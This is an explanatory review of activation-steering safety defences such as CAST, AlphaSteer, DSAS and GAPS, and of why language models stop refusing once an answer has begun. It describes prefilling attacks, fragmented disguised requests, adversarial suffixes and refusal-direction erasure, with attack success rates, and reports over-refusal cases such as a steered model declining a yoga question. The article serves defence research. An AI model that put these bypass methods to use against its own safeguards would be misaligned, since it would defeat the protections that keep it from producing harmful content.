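# Triggering safety steering during generation versus only at the prompt

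## Background: probes, refusal steering and prefilled answers

Safety steering methods change a large language model's activations while it runs so that it refuses harmful requests, without changing its trained weights. Many of these methods use a small classifier to score the activations for harm, and a high score turns the steering on. Designers can run the classifier once, after the model has processed the request and before it writes anything, or keep running it while the model writes its answer.

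### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chat software first wraps the user's message in a template. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, describe the usual layout: a marker that opens the user's turn, the message, a marker that closes the turn, and the assistant header, which consists of the template tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. The prompt is everything up to the end of that header, and the answer starts with the next token.

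*DUAL-BLADE* (2026), a paper on running language models with little memory, describes the two phases of generation. In the first, the model processes all the prompt tokens together in one pass and produces the first token of the answer. In the second, it takes each new token as input and produces the next, with one pass per token, until it emits a stop marker or reaches a length limit. At each layer, the model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. It caches these vectors so that it does not have to process the earlier text again.

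*PrefillShare* (2026) describes the second phase with an equation in which each step takes the newest token and the existing cache, and returns the next token and one more cache entry. Earlier entries don't change. So a defence that first intervenes at the fiftieth answer token leaves the entries from the first forty-nine as they were, unless it discards and recomputes them.

Probes and steering both work on the hidden state, the vector of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer. (Papers also call it an activation.) For Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, list 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. The hidden state of token i starts out as a fixed vector for that token, and each layer then adds to it twice. With some details left out, the two steps are:

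h_i ← h_i + Attention(h_1, …, h_i)

h_i ← h_i + MLP(h_i)

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, processes each token by itself. The list inside the attention step ends at i, so a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. For example, the hidden state of the fiftieth answer token can draw on the whole prompt and all fifty answer tokens, whoever wrote them.

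### Reading harm with a probe

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads hidden states and scores them for harm. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) uses about the simplest one possible:

z = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight from w, sums the results and adds a constant b. The second line converts the sum into a probability. Researchers find w and b by logistic regression on hidden states from examples labelled harmful or harmless. They then pick a threshold, and a score above it counts as an alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which an alarm lets the system run a countermeasure instead of continuing the answer.

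The formula does not specify which hidden state to use. Kramár and colleagues' basic linear probe averages the weighted sum over every token of the prompt. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) uses only the last prompt token, just before the model starts its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula but applies it at every token as the model generates its answer, so the score can rise partway through.

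Probes need little extra compute because the model computes its hidden states anyway. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared their best probes with Gemini models prompted to spot requests for help with cyber-attacks. The probes did about as well with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute, and the findings informed probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. The study covers only input monitoring.

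A probe's accuracy is harder to establish. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, Kwon's probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every harmful prompt outscores every harmless one. But this test was easy, because the harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a standard list of blunt requests, and the harmless ones were everyday instructions. The probe gave AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.97, while harmful prompts from another collection, with different wording, averaged only 0.49. When Kwon trained the probe on a mixture of harmful sources, it caught more harmful prompts, but its false alarm rate on harmless prompts that merely sound harmful rose from 12% to 64%.

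A probe's published accuracy depends on the dataset used to test it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold suited to one dataset does not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### Pushing towards refusal

A refusal vector is a direction in hidden-state space that makes refusal more likely when a defence adds it. The usual recipe is a subtraction. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, ran them through a model, and averaged the hidden states of each set at the same layer and the same template token:

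v = mean of h over harmful instructions − mean of h over harmless instructions

This gives one candidate vector for every layer and every template token after the instruction. The researchers tested the candidates on separate validation prompts and kept the one that was best at both causing refusals when added and removing them when erased. In 13 open-weight chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, erasing that single direction largely disabled refusal of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the hidden states directly and the behaviour changed as a result.

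Steering means changing hidden states while the model runs, usually by adding a vector, without changing the weights. The rule is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the hidden state at the chosen layer, v is the refusal vector and α sets the strength. Lee and colleagues note that a strong push can make the text incoherent and a weak one may do nothing. A negative α works in reverse and pushes the model towards compliance. The rule applies to one token at a time, so someone also has to decide which tokens receive it. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, add the vector to all the prompt tokens and again to each answer token as the model generates it. A defence could just as well begin at the first answer token, or at the two-hundredth.

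The rule applies the refusal vector regardless of what the request says. With the vector switched on, Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Steering therefore needs a probe or a similar check to decide when to apply the vector. Lee and colleagues' own method, CAST, adds it only when a condition on the model's hidden states is met.

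*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives evidence that the direction a probe reads need not be the direction a defence adds. The study extracts one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Adding either to a harmless instruction makes Llama 3 refuse, but the two had opposite effects on the model's behaviour in a prompting task designed to tell them apart. A model can represent a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it, and prefilled answers exploit this.

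### Prefilled answers

A prefill is text that someone else places at the start of the model's answer, which the model then continues. (Engineers also use "prefill" for the pass over the prompt. Here the word only ever means planted answer text.)

Prefilling began as an ordinary developer tool. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide to the company's Claude models, recommends it for setting the output format and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Starting the answer with an opening brace, for example, makes the model output structured data without introductory text. Developers also used it to resume interrupted answers and to get past refusals they thought unnecessary.

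The last of these uses is close to a prefilling attack, in which the planted text is compliant or harmful and is meant to get past a refusal. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) defines the attack by token positions. If the answer starts at position p and the attacker fixes its first k tokens, the model's own generation begins at position p + k, and the model treats the fixed tokens as text it has already written. The prefill can be a few words of agreement or several sentences of a harmful answer. Depth here means the number of answer tokens before the point under examination, so the model's first free token has depth k.

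Prefilling an answer takes very little skill, and on small models the attack works nearly every time. Kwon tried six short affirmative openings on a model that refused every plain harmful request. Refusal fell to between 0% and 37%, depending on the opening, and to 7% or less for most of them. Larger models in Kwon's tests still refused somewhat more often under the prefill, with refusal falling from 98% to 24% in a model of 7 billion parameters and from 100% to 15% in one of 14 billion. Researchers often attribute the attack's success to shallow alignment, meaning safety training that acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer.

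A provider can block prefilled answers. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude models from version 4.6 on reject any request that ends in a partly written answer, while earlier versions still accept them. Open-weight models lack this protection because whoever runs the model controls every input token.

### Measuring attacks and false alarms

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that yield harmful content. Papers measure it differently, so their rates are not directly comparable. Yang and colleagues use a separate classifier model to judge only the newly generated text, so a harmful prefill does not count as a success by itself. Cheng and colleagues count any completion that gets past refusal. Kwon searches for stock refusal phrases, which on its own could count evasive or garbled text as compliance. A follow-up check of the content found that 94% of the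 non-refusals were coherent harmful text, so this method caused little error in that study.

Over-refusal means refusing, or cutting off, an answer to a harmless request. The standard tests use harmless prompts that sound bad, such as XSTest's question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. These tests are deliberately hard, and over-refusal rates are much lower on ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic ran their full system, which combines probes with larger classifiers, on live traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Kwon's probe flagged 12% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but that figure describes a different set of requests. A deployed system needs to be tested on both.

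Either measure is easy to satisfy alone. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

### One request in three versions

Suppose a user asks a chat model how to make a dangerous toxin.

In the plain version, the user makes the harmful request directly. A probe at the last prompt token gives a high score, and the model refuses in its first few words. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 100 plain harmful requests in Kwon's test, so a defence could not raise the refusal rate there.

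In the prefilled version, the prompt is the same, but the attacker also writes a few agreeable words at the start of the answer. This reduced refusals in Kwon's test from 100 out of 100 to 3. The probe's score at the last prompt token stayed the same, because the planted words come later and a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point. The requests that the model went on to answer averaged 0.975 on the probe, against 0.055 for harmless ones, so the probe distinguished them from harmless requests before the answer began.

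In the disguised version, the attacker rewrites the request and leaves the answer alone. The request never names the toxin. It is split into fragments spread through innocent-looking material, and the model has to put them together before it can answer. This changes the probe's input at the end of the prompt, and the score may well be low. The opening of the answer may also look innocent, with the harmful part arriving some hundreds of tokens in. Cunningham and colleagues found that attacks of this type often become detectable only once the model has started to respond, because the answer puts the fragments back together. The classifiers in that comparison were separate language models, so whether a linear probe on hidden states picks up the same change is a separate empirical question.

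A defence needs a trigger, the rule that turns a probe's score into a decision to intervene. A prompt check evaluates the trigger once, before the model generates the first token of its answer. That could be enough for the prefilled version if the resulting steering can overcome the planted words, but a disguised request that passes the check isn't checked again. A decoding check evaluates the trigger repeatedly while the model generates the answer, so it may catch harm that appears late. However, each extra check could also raise a false alarm on a harmless answer, and by the time a late alarm comes, the harmful text is already in the cache and influencing the next token.

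## When the check runs and when the steering runs

A conditional steering defence has one schedule for how often it evaluates the trigger and another for which tokens it steers. Papers tend to describe both with a single phrase, such as "conditional steering" or "token-level steering", so readers can easily confuse the two. For example, a defence that is steering at token 300 may have checked the trigger only once, on the prompt, and kept steering since.

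Suppose a model writes a 200-token answer that turns harmful at token 60. A prompt check runs before token 1, so the defence steers either all 200 tokens or none. A decoding check might raise its first alarm around token 60. The defence could then steer only the tokens whose own score is high, stopping if the score drops at token 75. Or it could latch, steering every remaining token after the first alarm regardless of later scores.

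Two recent methods recompute the steering at every token. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS; Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate steering strength for each token. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) also chooses which entries of the hidden state to change. Lee and colleagues' Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) appears twice in the table below because their paper describes it in two ways.

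| Trigger runs | Steering runs | Example | What one false alarm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on the prompt | On every answer token, if the trigger fires | CAST, as Lee and colleagues describe it in their appendix | Steers the whole answer |
| At every token | On that token only | DSAS, by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues; GAPS, by Fereidouni and colleagues | Steers one token |
| At every token | From the first alarm to the end | CAST, as Lee and colleagues describe it in their main text | Steers the rest of the answer |

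Steering a single token can affect later tokens even after the steering has stopped. The change carries into the token's cache entries at higher layers, which later tokens can still attend to. Steering may also change which word the model picks next, and that word stays in the text.

### CAST step by step

CAST needs two vectors for each layer it uses. It uses the condition vector c for the check and the behaviour vector v, here a refusal vector, for the steering.

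To build the condition vector used to check for harmfulness, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 in each of 45 categories, and paired each one with a random harmless instruction. They averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each prompt, centred the averages, and took the first principal component, the direction along which the averages vary most. For the behaviour vector used for steering, they combined 100 harmless instructions with 100 typical answer openings that refuse or comply, and averaged the hidden states over the openings only.

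When the model runs, CAST applies this rule:

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

The inner part projects the hidden state h onto the condition vector:

proj_c h = ((c · h) / (c · c)) c

CAST then takes the cosine similarity between h and this projection. With a little algebra, that comes to

|c · h| / (|c| |h|)

which is 1 when h lies along c (in either direction) and 0 when the two are at right angles. In practice the researchers also pass the projection through a tanh function, which squashes large values. The function f compares the similarity with a threshold θ and returns 1 or 0. If it returns 1, CAST adds αv, and if it returns 0 the hidden state stays as it was.

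The harmful side of the threshold can be the low side. In Hermes 2 Pro, an open-weight model built on Llama 3 8B, the trigger fires when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. An automatic search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison, using a score that balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms. Steering is applied at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24, so the result of the check is ready before the model reaches the layers that may need steering. The check comes before the steered layers in all seven models tested.

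The test set had 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Without steering, Hermes 2 Pro refused 19% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones. With the refusal vector always on, it refused 98% of the harmful prompts and 92% of the harmless ones. Adding the check changed those rates to 83% and 2.4%, which eliminated nearly all the false refusals but lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by about 15 points. None of the tests inserted text into the answer.

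### Which schedule CAST follows

In their main text, Lee and colleagues write that once the condition is met during generation, CAST adds the behaviour vector to all later passes, and that the model can respond to conditions "in the input or generated text". Taken literally, this means that CAST keeps checking the condition during decoding until it is met. But in an appendix on the generation process, they write that CAST checks the condition only in the first full pass, because they are conditioning on the prompt, and that this avoids repeating the check for each new token. If the condition holds in that pass, CAST adds the behaviour vector to every later one.

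The appendix is the better guide to what they ran. It specifically covers the generation loop and matches the accompanying diagram. The condition vectors also come from prompts, and the experiments measure how well CAST sorts prompts. The sentence in the main text is best read as describing what the formula would allow.

Fereidouni and colleagues class CAST as a token-level method and write it as

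h_t ← h_t + α g(h_t) v

where t is the generation step and g is a gate, a number that multiplies the steering strength. For CAST the gate is 1 or 0, depending on the current hidden state. Under this equation the check runs at every step and the steering stops as soon as the gate returns to 0, which matches neither of the original descriptions. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, by contrast, describe CAST as a binary decision based on the input, in line with the appendix.

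The confusion probably starts with the original formula, which has no token index. It is equally valid for one hidden state at the end of the prompt and for every hidden state in the answer, and adding a subscript t turns a prompt check into a decoding check without changing anything else on the page. That is a reasonable extension of CAST, but it is a different defence. It can react to harm that first appears at token 60, and the version in the appendix can't. So the CAST results in the GAPS paper, if they follow its equation, don't tell us how the original schedule performs. The reverse also holds, and a criticism of CAST for checking only once doesn't apply to the token-level version. (Software may also process a planted answer opening in the same first pass as the prompt, which bears on the claim that such gates are blind to prefilling.)

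### AlphaSteer: a correction with no threshold

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, do away with the separate trigger. Their rule is

h′ = h + λΔh

where λ is the strength and Δ is a matrix, learned separately for each steered layer. They want Δh to be close to zero when h comes from a harmless prompt and close to the refusal vector r when it comes from a harmful one. The same multiplication then does the work of both the check and the push.

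To get the first property, they collect hidden states from harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H_b and look for directions at right angles to all of them. These directions form the null space. A projection matrix P keeps only the part of a hidden state that lies in the null space, so PH_b = 0. They then build Δ as a product:

Δ = Δ̃P

Whatever Δ̃ contains, a harmless hidden state from the training set is wiped out before it gets there. That leaves Δ̃ free to handle the second property. Sheng and colleagues choose it to minimise

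‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖ + a‖Δ̃P‖

where H_m holds hidden states from harmful prompts, every column of R is a copy of r, and the second term, weighted by a, discourages overfitting. The problem has a closed-form solution. Fitting took 90 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, against 20 minutes for training the model to refuse on the same amount of data.

As a made-up example, suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the harmless prompts give (3, 0) and (5, 0). The null space is then the second axis, and P sets the first number to zero. A harmful prompt at (4, 2) becomes (0, 2), which Δ̃ can map to r. A borderline prompt at (4, 1) becomes (0, 1) and gets half of r. The steering grows with the part of the hidden state that harmless prompts don't use, with no threshold at which it switches on.

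On real data, harmless prompts still get a small push. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 harmless prompts, far more than a hidden state has dimensions, so there may be no direction at right angles to all of their hidden states. They therefore treat the directions in which the harmless hidden states are weakest as the null space.

The AlphaSteer paper tests its method against seven jailbreaks, all of which rewrite or wrap the request, but doesn't test prefilling. With AlphaSteer, the average share of attacks defeated rose from 48% to 92% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 25% to 98% on Gemma 2 9B. The Llama model complied with 91% of XSTest's harmless prompts with AlphaSteer and 92% without it. Adding the refusal vector for every prompt defeated every attack on the same model, but cut compliance with the harmless prompts to 4%.

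In Sheng and colleagues' comparison, CAST scored 0% on both maths tests in all three models. They attribute this to CAST mistaking maths problems for malicious prompts. When a prompt check makes this mistake, the whole answer is steered and the model cannot recover. But the zeros depend on how they set up CAST. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used it to reduce toxicity instead, one of their models kept its full score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

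It is harder to tell which tokens AlphaSteer alters. Sheng and colleagues fit the matrices on the last token of each prompt and call h the prompt activation. But their equations index h by layer and not by token, and their implementation details give the steering strength and layers but not the token positions. Their compute analysis counts one matrix multiplication per steered layer, which is consistent with either a single correction on the prompt or a new one at each token.

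If AlphaSteer changes only the prompt's hidden states, it is a prompt check with a graded output, and it affects the answer through the cache. If it also changes every answer token, it behaves like a decoding check, because each correction depends on that token's own hidden state. The null-space argument would then be weaker, because it covers hidden states like those at the end of a harmless prompt, and those in the middle of a harmless answer may differ. However, the Llama model's accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose from 81% to 84% with AlphaSteer, so any unwanted steering did not visibly harm performance there.

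### Gates recomputed at every token

DSAS works on top of an existing steering method. If T(h) is the hidden state after full steering, DSAS blends it with the original:

h′ = (1 − g(h)) h + g(h) T(h)

When T adds a vector, T(h) = h + λv, and the expression simplifies to

h′ = h + g(h) λv

The gate g(h) is the probability given by a logistic probe, so a token that scores 0.9 gets 90% of the steering push. Each steered layer has its own probe, and this gating applies to both prompt and answer tokens.

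Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the probes on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence because a label on a whole sentence doesn't show which of its words are toxic. In use, however, the probe scores single tokens rather than the sentence averages it was trained on. They also reduced the averages to five principal components before fitting, because with so few examples and thousands of numbers per hidden state, a probe could separate the training sentences by chance.

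Steering at one layer also affects the score at the next. If steering has already moved a hidden state away from the toxic region, the probe at the next layer gives it a lower score, so the steering there is weaker.

The evaluation of DSAS used prompts designed to draw out toxic text, and a separate classifier scored the completions. Stronger steering nearly always reduces toxicity but eventually damages the model, so a fair comparison holds every method to the same limits on damage. The table gives the lowest toxicity each method reached while perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose by no more than 5% and the MMLU score fell by no more than 3%.

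| Toxicity score (%) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Fixed vector on every token | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| The same vector with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

The second and third rows give the most direct comparison because they use the same vector and differ only in the gate. DSAS helped in all three models. The comparison with CAST is less informative about schedules because CAST also uses a different probe and steering method. The results there were also mixed. On the largest model, CAST did better than DSAS combined with either of two other steering methods. Those combinations scored 12.8% and 13.8%.

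In a small demonstration more relevant to refusal, the same paper's researchers used DSAS to steer away from sentences about bananas and towards sentences that refuse on policy grounds. Given an opening about a monkey that loves bananas, the three printed steered continuations turned to text files, cheese or apples, and none contained a refusal. On an unrelated story opening, DSAS stayed close to the original continuation, while two of the three fixed interventions drifted into programming. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that token-by-token steering can suppress a subject without making the model decline the request.

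GAPS is more selective again. CAST and DSAS add the full vector v whenever they steer, which changes every number in the hidden state. Fereidouni and colleagues call each of these numbers a neuron, and they argue that many neurons carry no information about the unwanted behaviour, while others may already be where they should be. Their full rule is

h_t ← h_t + α g(h_t) (m_sep ⊙ m_post(h_t)) ⊙ v

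where g is the gate from CAST or DSAS, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the two masks m_sep and m_post contain only ones and zeros.

The researchers compute m_sep once, in advance. For each neuron, they use the AUC to measure how well its value alone separates unwanted from wanted text. They keep the neuron only if its AUC is more than seven standard deviations from the value expected by chance. With 700 examples of each kind, that means an AUC below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

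GAPS recomputes m_post at every token. Each neuron has two bell curves, fitted beforehand to its values in unwanted and wanted text. GAPS pushes a neuron only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted curve. For example, if a neuron averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in other text, with equal spread, GAPS pushes it when its value is 1.4 but not when it is 0.6. At each generation step, GAPS applies the update to the newest token.

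The experiments used Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 1.7B, with the same limits on perplexity and MMLU. Gemma's rate of toxic completions fell from 6.5% to 3.5% with DSAS and to 0.5% with DSAS and GAPS together. A second task, keeping everyday concepts such as "baby" or "cloud" out of the text, was harder. With both masks, the concepts still appeared at 49% to 61% of their original rate.

Most of the gain came from m_post. Used alone, it did better than m_sep alone in seven of eight combinations of model, task and gate. On Qwen with DSAS, toxicity was lower with m_post alone (1.9%) than with both masks together (2.3%). So looking at the current hidden state has some value when choosing what to change. The comparison doesn't show that a check on the prompt would have missed the toxic text, because both masks were used with a gate that already ran at every token.

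Neither paper's main experiments include a prefilling attack. The toxicity tests slightly resemble one because the model continues an opening someone else wrote, but they contain no harmful request to refuse, and their steering vectors point from toxic text towards non-toxic text. The results therefore don't show whether either gate could restore a refusal after an attacker prefills the response with agreement.

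### What checking once gains and gives up

Checking only once saves very little computation for a linear gate. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues count 2d + 2 operations per token per layer, where d is the length of the hidden state. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 262,000 operations per token, while the model itself does billions. The number of operations in GAPS is also proportional to d. The matrix in AlphaSteer takes about 17 million multiplications per steered layer, so running it only on the prompt would save more. Even that is small next to the model's own work, so saving computation is by itself a weak reason to check only once.

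Stability is a better reason to check only the prompt. The check finishes before the model writes anything, so the words the model samples can't change the result. The steering then has the same strength throughout the answer, which makes it easier to tune and test.

A gate that runs at every token creates a feedback loop because steering changes the next token, which changes the gate's next score. If the steering works and the model starts to refuse, the score could fall and switch the steering off a few tokens into the refusal. A latch, which keeps steering on once it is triggered, would prevent this, but a false alarm on one token would then cause steering for the rest of the answer.

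A prompt check cannot correct itself later if it misses a disguised request or flags a maths problem as harmful. A decoding check can still turn steering on or off at the token where the score changes.

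## Why refusals fail once an answer has begun

A check during decoding is useful only if the model fails to stop itself. Chat models reliably refuse plain harmful requests. Their design also allows them to stop partway through an answer, but they rarely do. Once an answer has started to comply, most models continue it, even if they would have refused the same request when starting from scratch.

### Shallow alignment

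The usual explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by comparing aligned models, which have had safety training, with their base versions, which have only learned to predict text.

Some simple probability shows how a shallow model can look safe. The chance that a model gives a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

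P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Safety training can make the product zero by changing only P(h₁ | x), where h₁ is the first token of the harmful answer. In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, the model never produces h₁ but would complete the harmful answer with certainty if h₁ were already in place. Such a model passes any test that starts from an empty answer, even though an attacker can get the harmful answer by supplying h₁.

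Chat models begin most of their refusals with a few stock phrases. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a chat version of Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To test how much these phrases matter, Qi and colleagues made base models begin their answers with them. Without a forced opening, the Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, as judged by GPT-4. Opening with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that to 2.1%, and reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. With other refusal openings, 3% to 16% of answers were harmful.

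These base models had no safety training, so they were only continuing the text. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to give the instructions, and a model trained on enough text learns this pattern. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut and achieve most of its visible effect by making refusal openings more likely, without changing how the model continues after them.

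To see whether aligned models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured how far their predictions differ from the base model's at each position in a harmful answer. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_k = Σ_w P_aligned(w | x, y_<k) · log [ P_aligned(w | x, y_<k) / P_base(w | x, y_<k) ]

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, and y_<k is the harmful answer up to position k. If both models make the same predictions, D_k is zero. A jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied the harmful answers, so both models in each pair processed the same text. In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. After that, the aligned model predicted much the same words as a model with no safety training.

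Part of that decline could occur because a longer partial answer leaves fewer plausible next words for two models to disagree about. But the context doesn't force them to agree. When Qi and colleagues retrained Llama 2 to refuse partway through an answer, it diverged from the base model much more at later positions than it had before, on the same texts.

Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. When people write example answers for a model to imitate, they don't write ones that start with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap because it scores answers that the model itself produces. If the model almost always opens with a refusal, training almost never penalizes how it would continue a harmful opening.

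If this account is right, prefilling a few tokens of a harmful answer should be enough to prevent a refusal, and further tokens should add little. Qi and colleagues prefilled the start of each harmful answer and let Llama 2 7B Chat continue. The attack success rate was close to zero with no prefill, 42% with five tokens, 52% with ten, 56% with 20 and 57% with 40. About nine-tenths of the rise came within the first ten tokens, roughly where the aligned and base models diverge most.

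### Refusal at greater depths

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from dozens of tokens to thousands. Capable models rarely write long harmful answers, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and collected answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They used the first part of each answer as the start of another model's response, let that model write 50 more tokens, and searched those for refusal phrases.

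With 25 planted tokens, refusal rates on AdvBench dropped from about 100% to below 10%, including for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. At 500 tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused 0.4% of AdvBench requests and between 0% and 1.3% of requests in three other collections. Zhang and colleagues use these results to argue for their defence, which reads or prompts the model again mid-answer.

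A response without a refusal phrase is not always harmful. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) scored the same kind of attack in two ways, with six planted tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench, a search for refusal phrases gave an attack success rate of 73%, while a model trained to judge harmful answers gave 23%. For Vicuna 13B, an older open-weight model, both methods gave about 90%. The refusal rates from Zhang and colleagues are therefore good evidence that models stop refusing, but they can overstate how often the models then produce dangerous text.

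Xue and colleagues also compared Vicuna 13B with Wizard-Vicuna 13B, which they treat as its counterpart without safety training. The aligned model did no better against prefilling. Shallow alignment predicts this result, but one pair of models can't establish it in general, and the other models in the study varied widely. Only about 20% of the attacks succeeded against Llama 2 13B, by either method of scoring.

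Newer models are still vulnerable to prefill attacks. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six providers on 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used 23 kinds of prefill, with five variants of each, and counted an attack as successful only if two separate safety classifiers both rated the text generated after the prefill as substantial help. An attacker who could try every prefill would succeed on close to 100% of the requests against nearly all the large recent models, and on 75% against the most resistant of them, Qwen3-Next Thinking.

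These rates are high partly because the attacker gets 115 attempts at each request. One version of DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests when asked each one 115 times without a prefill. But prefills clearly made the difference for Kimi K2 Thinking, which was among the models that refused most consistently without them. A single kind of prefill, with five tries per request, succeeded against it more than 90% of the time.

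Struppek and colleagues found that large and small models in most families were about equally vulnerable to prefill attacks. In one family of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, the larger models were easier to attack. Some reasoning models partly resisted generic prefills, but prefills tailored to the model worked better on them.

Anthropic's block on prefilled answers also covers its newer models Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which return an error when a request contains one, according to the company's migration guide for Fable 5.1. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat the Claude Sonnet 4 test on these models, and the block doesn't show whether their refusals would hold once an answer has begun.

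The depth of refusal still matters for models that reject prefills, because an attacker may get the model to write the compliant opening itself. Qi and colleagues give the example of adversarial suffixes, which an attacker finds by automated search and adds to a request. The search typically looks for a string that makes an opening such as "Sure, here is" as likely as possible. Repeated sampling at unusual settings can also, by chance, produce an opening that isn't a refusal. Either way, the model then continues from its own words much as it would from a prefill.

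### Why the model carries on

Shallow alignment describes where refusal is weak, but it doesn't explain what happens inside the model when refusal fails after a prefill. The prefilled words might suppress a safety mechanism that would otherwise have fired, or the model might just be writing a plausible continuation, as it does with all text. Kwon, whose probe showed that Qwen2.5-1.5B still registers the request as harmful, ran an experiment to separate these explanations.

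The experiment works on attention, the step through which one token draws on earlier ones. For each earlier token j, the model computes a score s_j and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

a_j = e^(s_j) / Σ_i e^(s_i)

Kwon added ln(1 − λ) to the attention score of every prefill token, which multiplies that token's e^(s_j) by 1 − λ. When λ is 1, the prefill tokens get no attention weight and the other tokens share all of it. Kwon did this in every layer for the first nine decoding steps, which covered half of the text under study. After that, the model could attend to the prefill as usual.

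Removing a lot of attention from anywhere might impair a model enough to disrupt a harmful answer, so the control removed the same amount from parts of the prompt and left the prefill alone. Each condition used 100 harmful requests, and an answer counted as harmful if it contained harmful step-by-step material.

| Attention removed | Refused | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
| To the prefill, early steps | 24% | 18% |
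| To the prompt, same amount, early steps | 1% | 50% |
| To the prefill, early steps, half strength | 3% | 49% |
| To the prefill, late steps | 4% | 53% |
| To the prefill, all steps | 29% | 3% |

In Kwon's experiment, refusal rose from 3% to 24% when early answer tokens could not attend to the prefill, compared with 1% in the control. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from the control is 12 to 30 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model, gave almost the same result, with 25% refusal against 1%. Blocking attention to the prefill had little effect on harmless requests with the same opening, where refusal rose from 0% to 4%.

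The timing of the cut mattered. Cutting the prefill late had no effect, probably because the model had by then written enough harmful text of its own to continue the answer without it.

Even with the early cut, about three-quarters of the answers contained no refusal. One reason is that the cut doesn't change how the model predicts the first token it generates itself, because that prediction comes from the hidden state of the last prefilled token. The prefill therefore still influences that first generated token, and later tokens can attend to it.

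In the table, harmful content also fell by more than refusals rose. The early cut lowered harmful content by 33 points but raised refusals by only 21. Cutting at every step almost eliminated harmful content, but refusals reached just 29%. Many answers therefore stopped being harmful without becoming refusals, which would be odd if the cut mainly released a suppressed safety mechanism.

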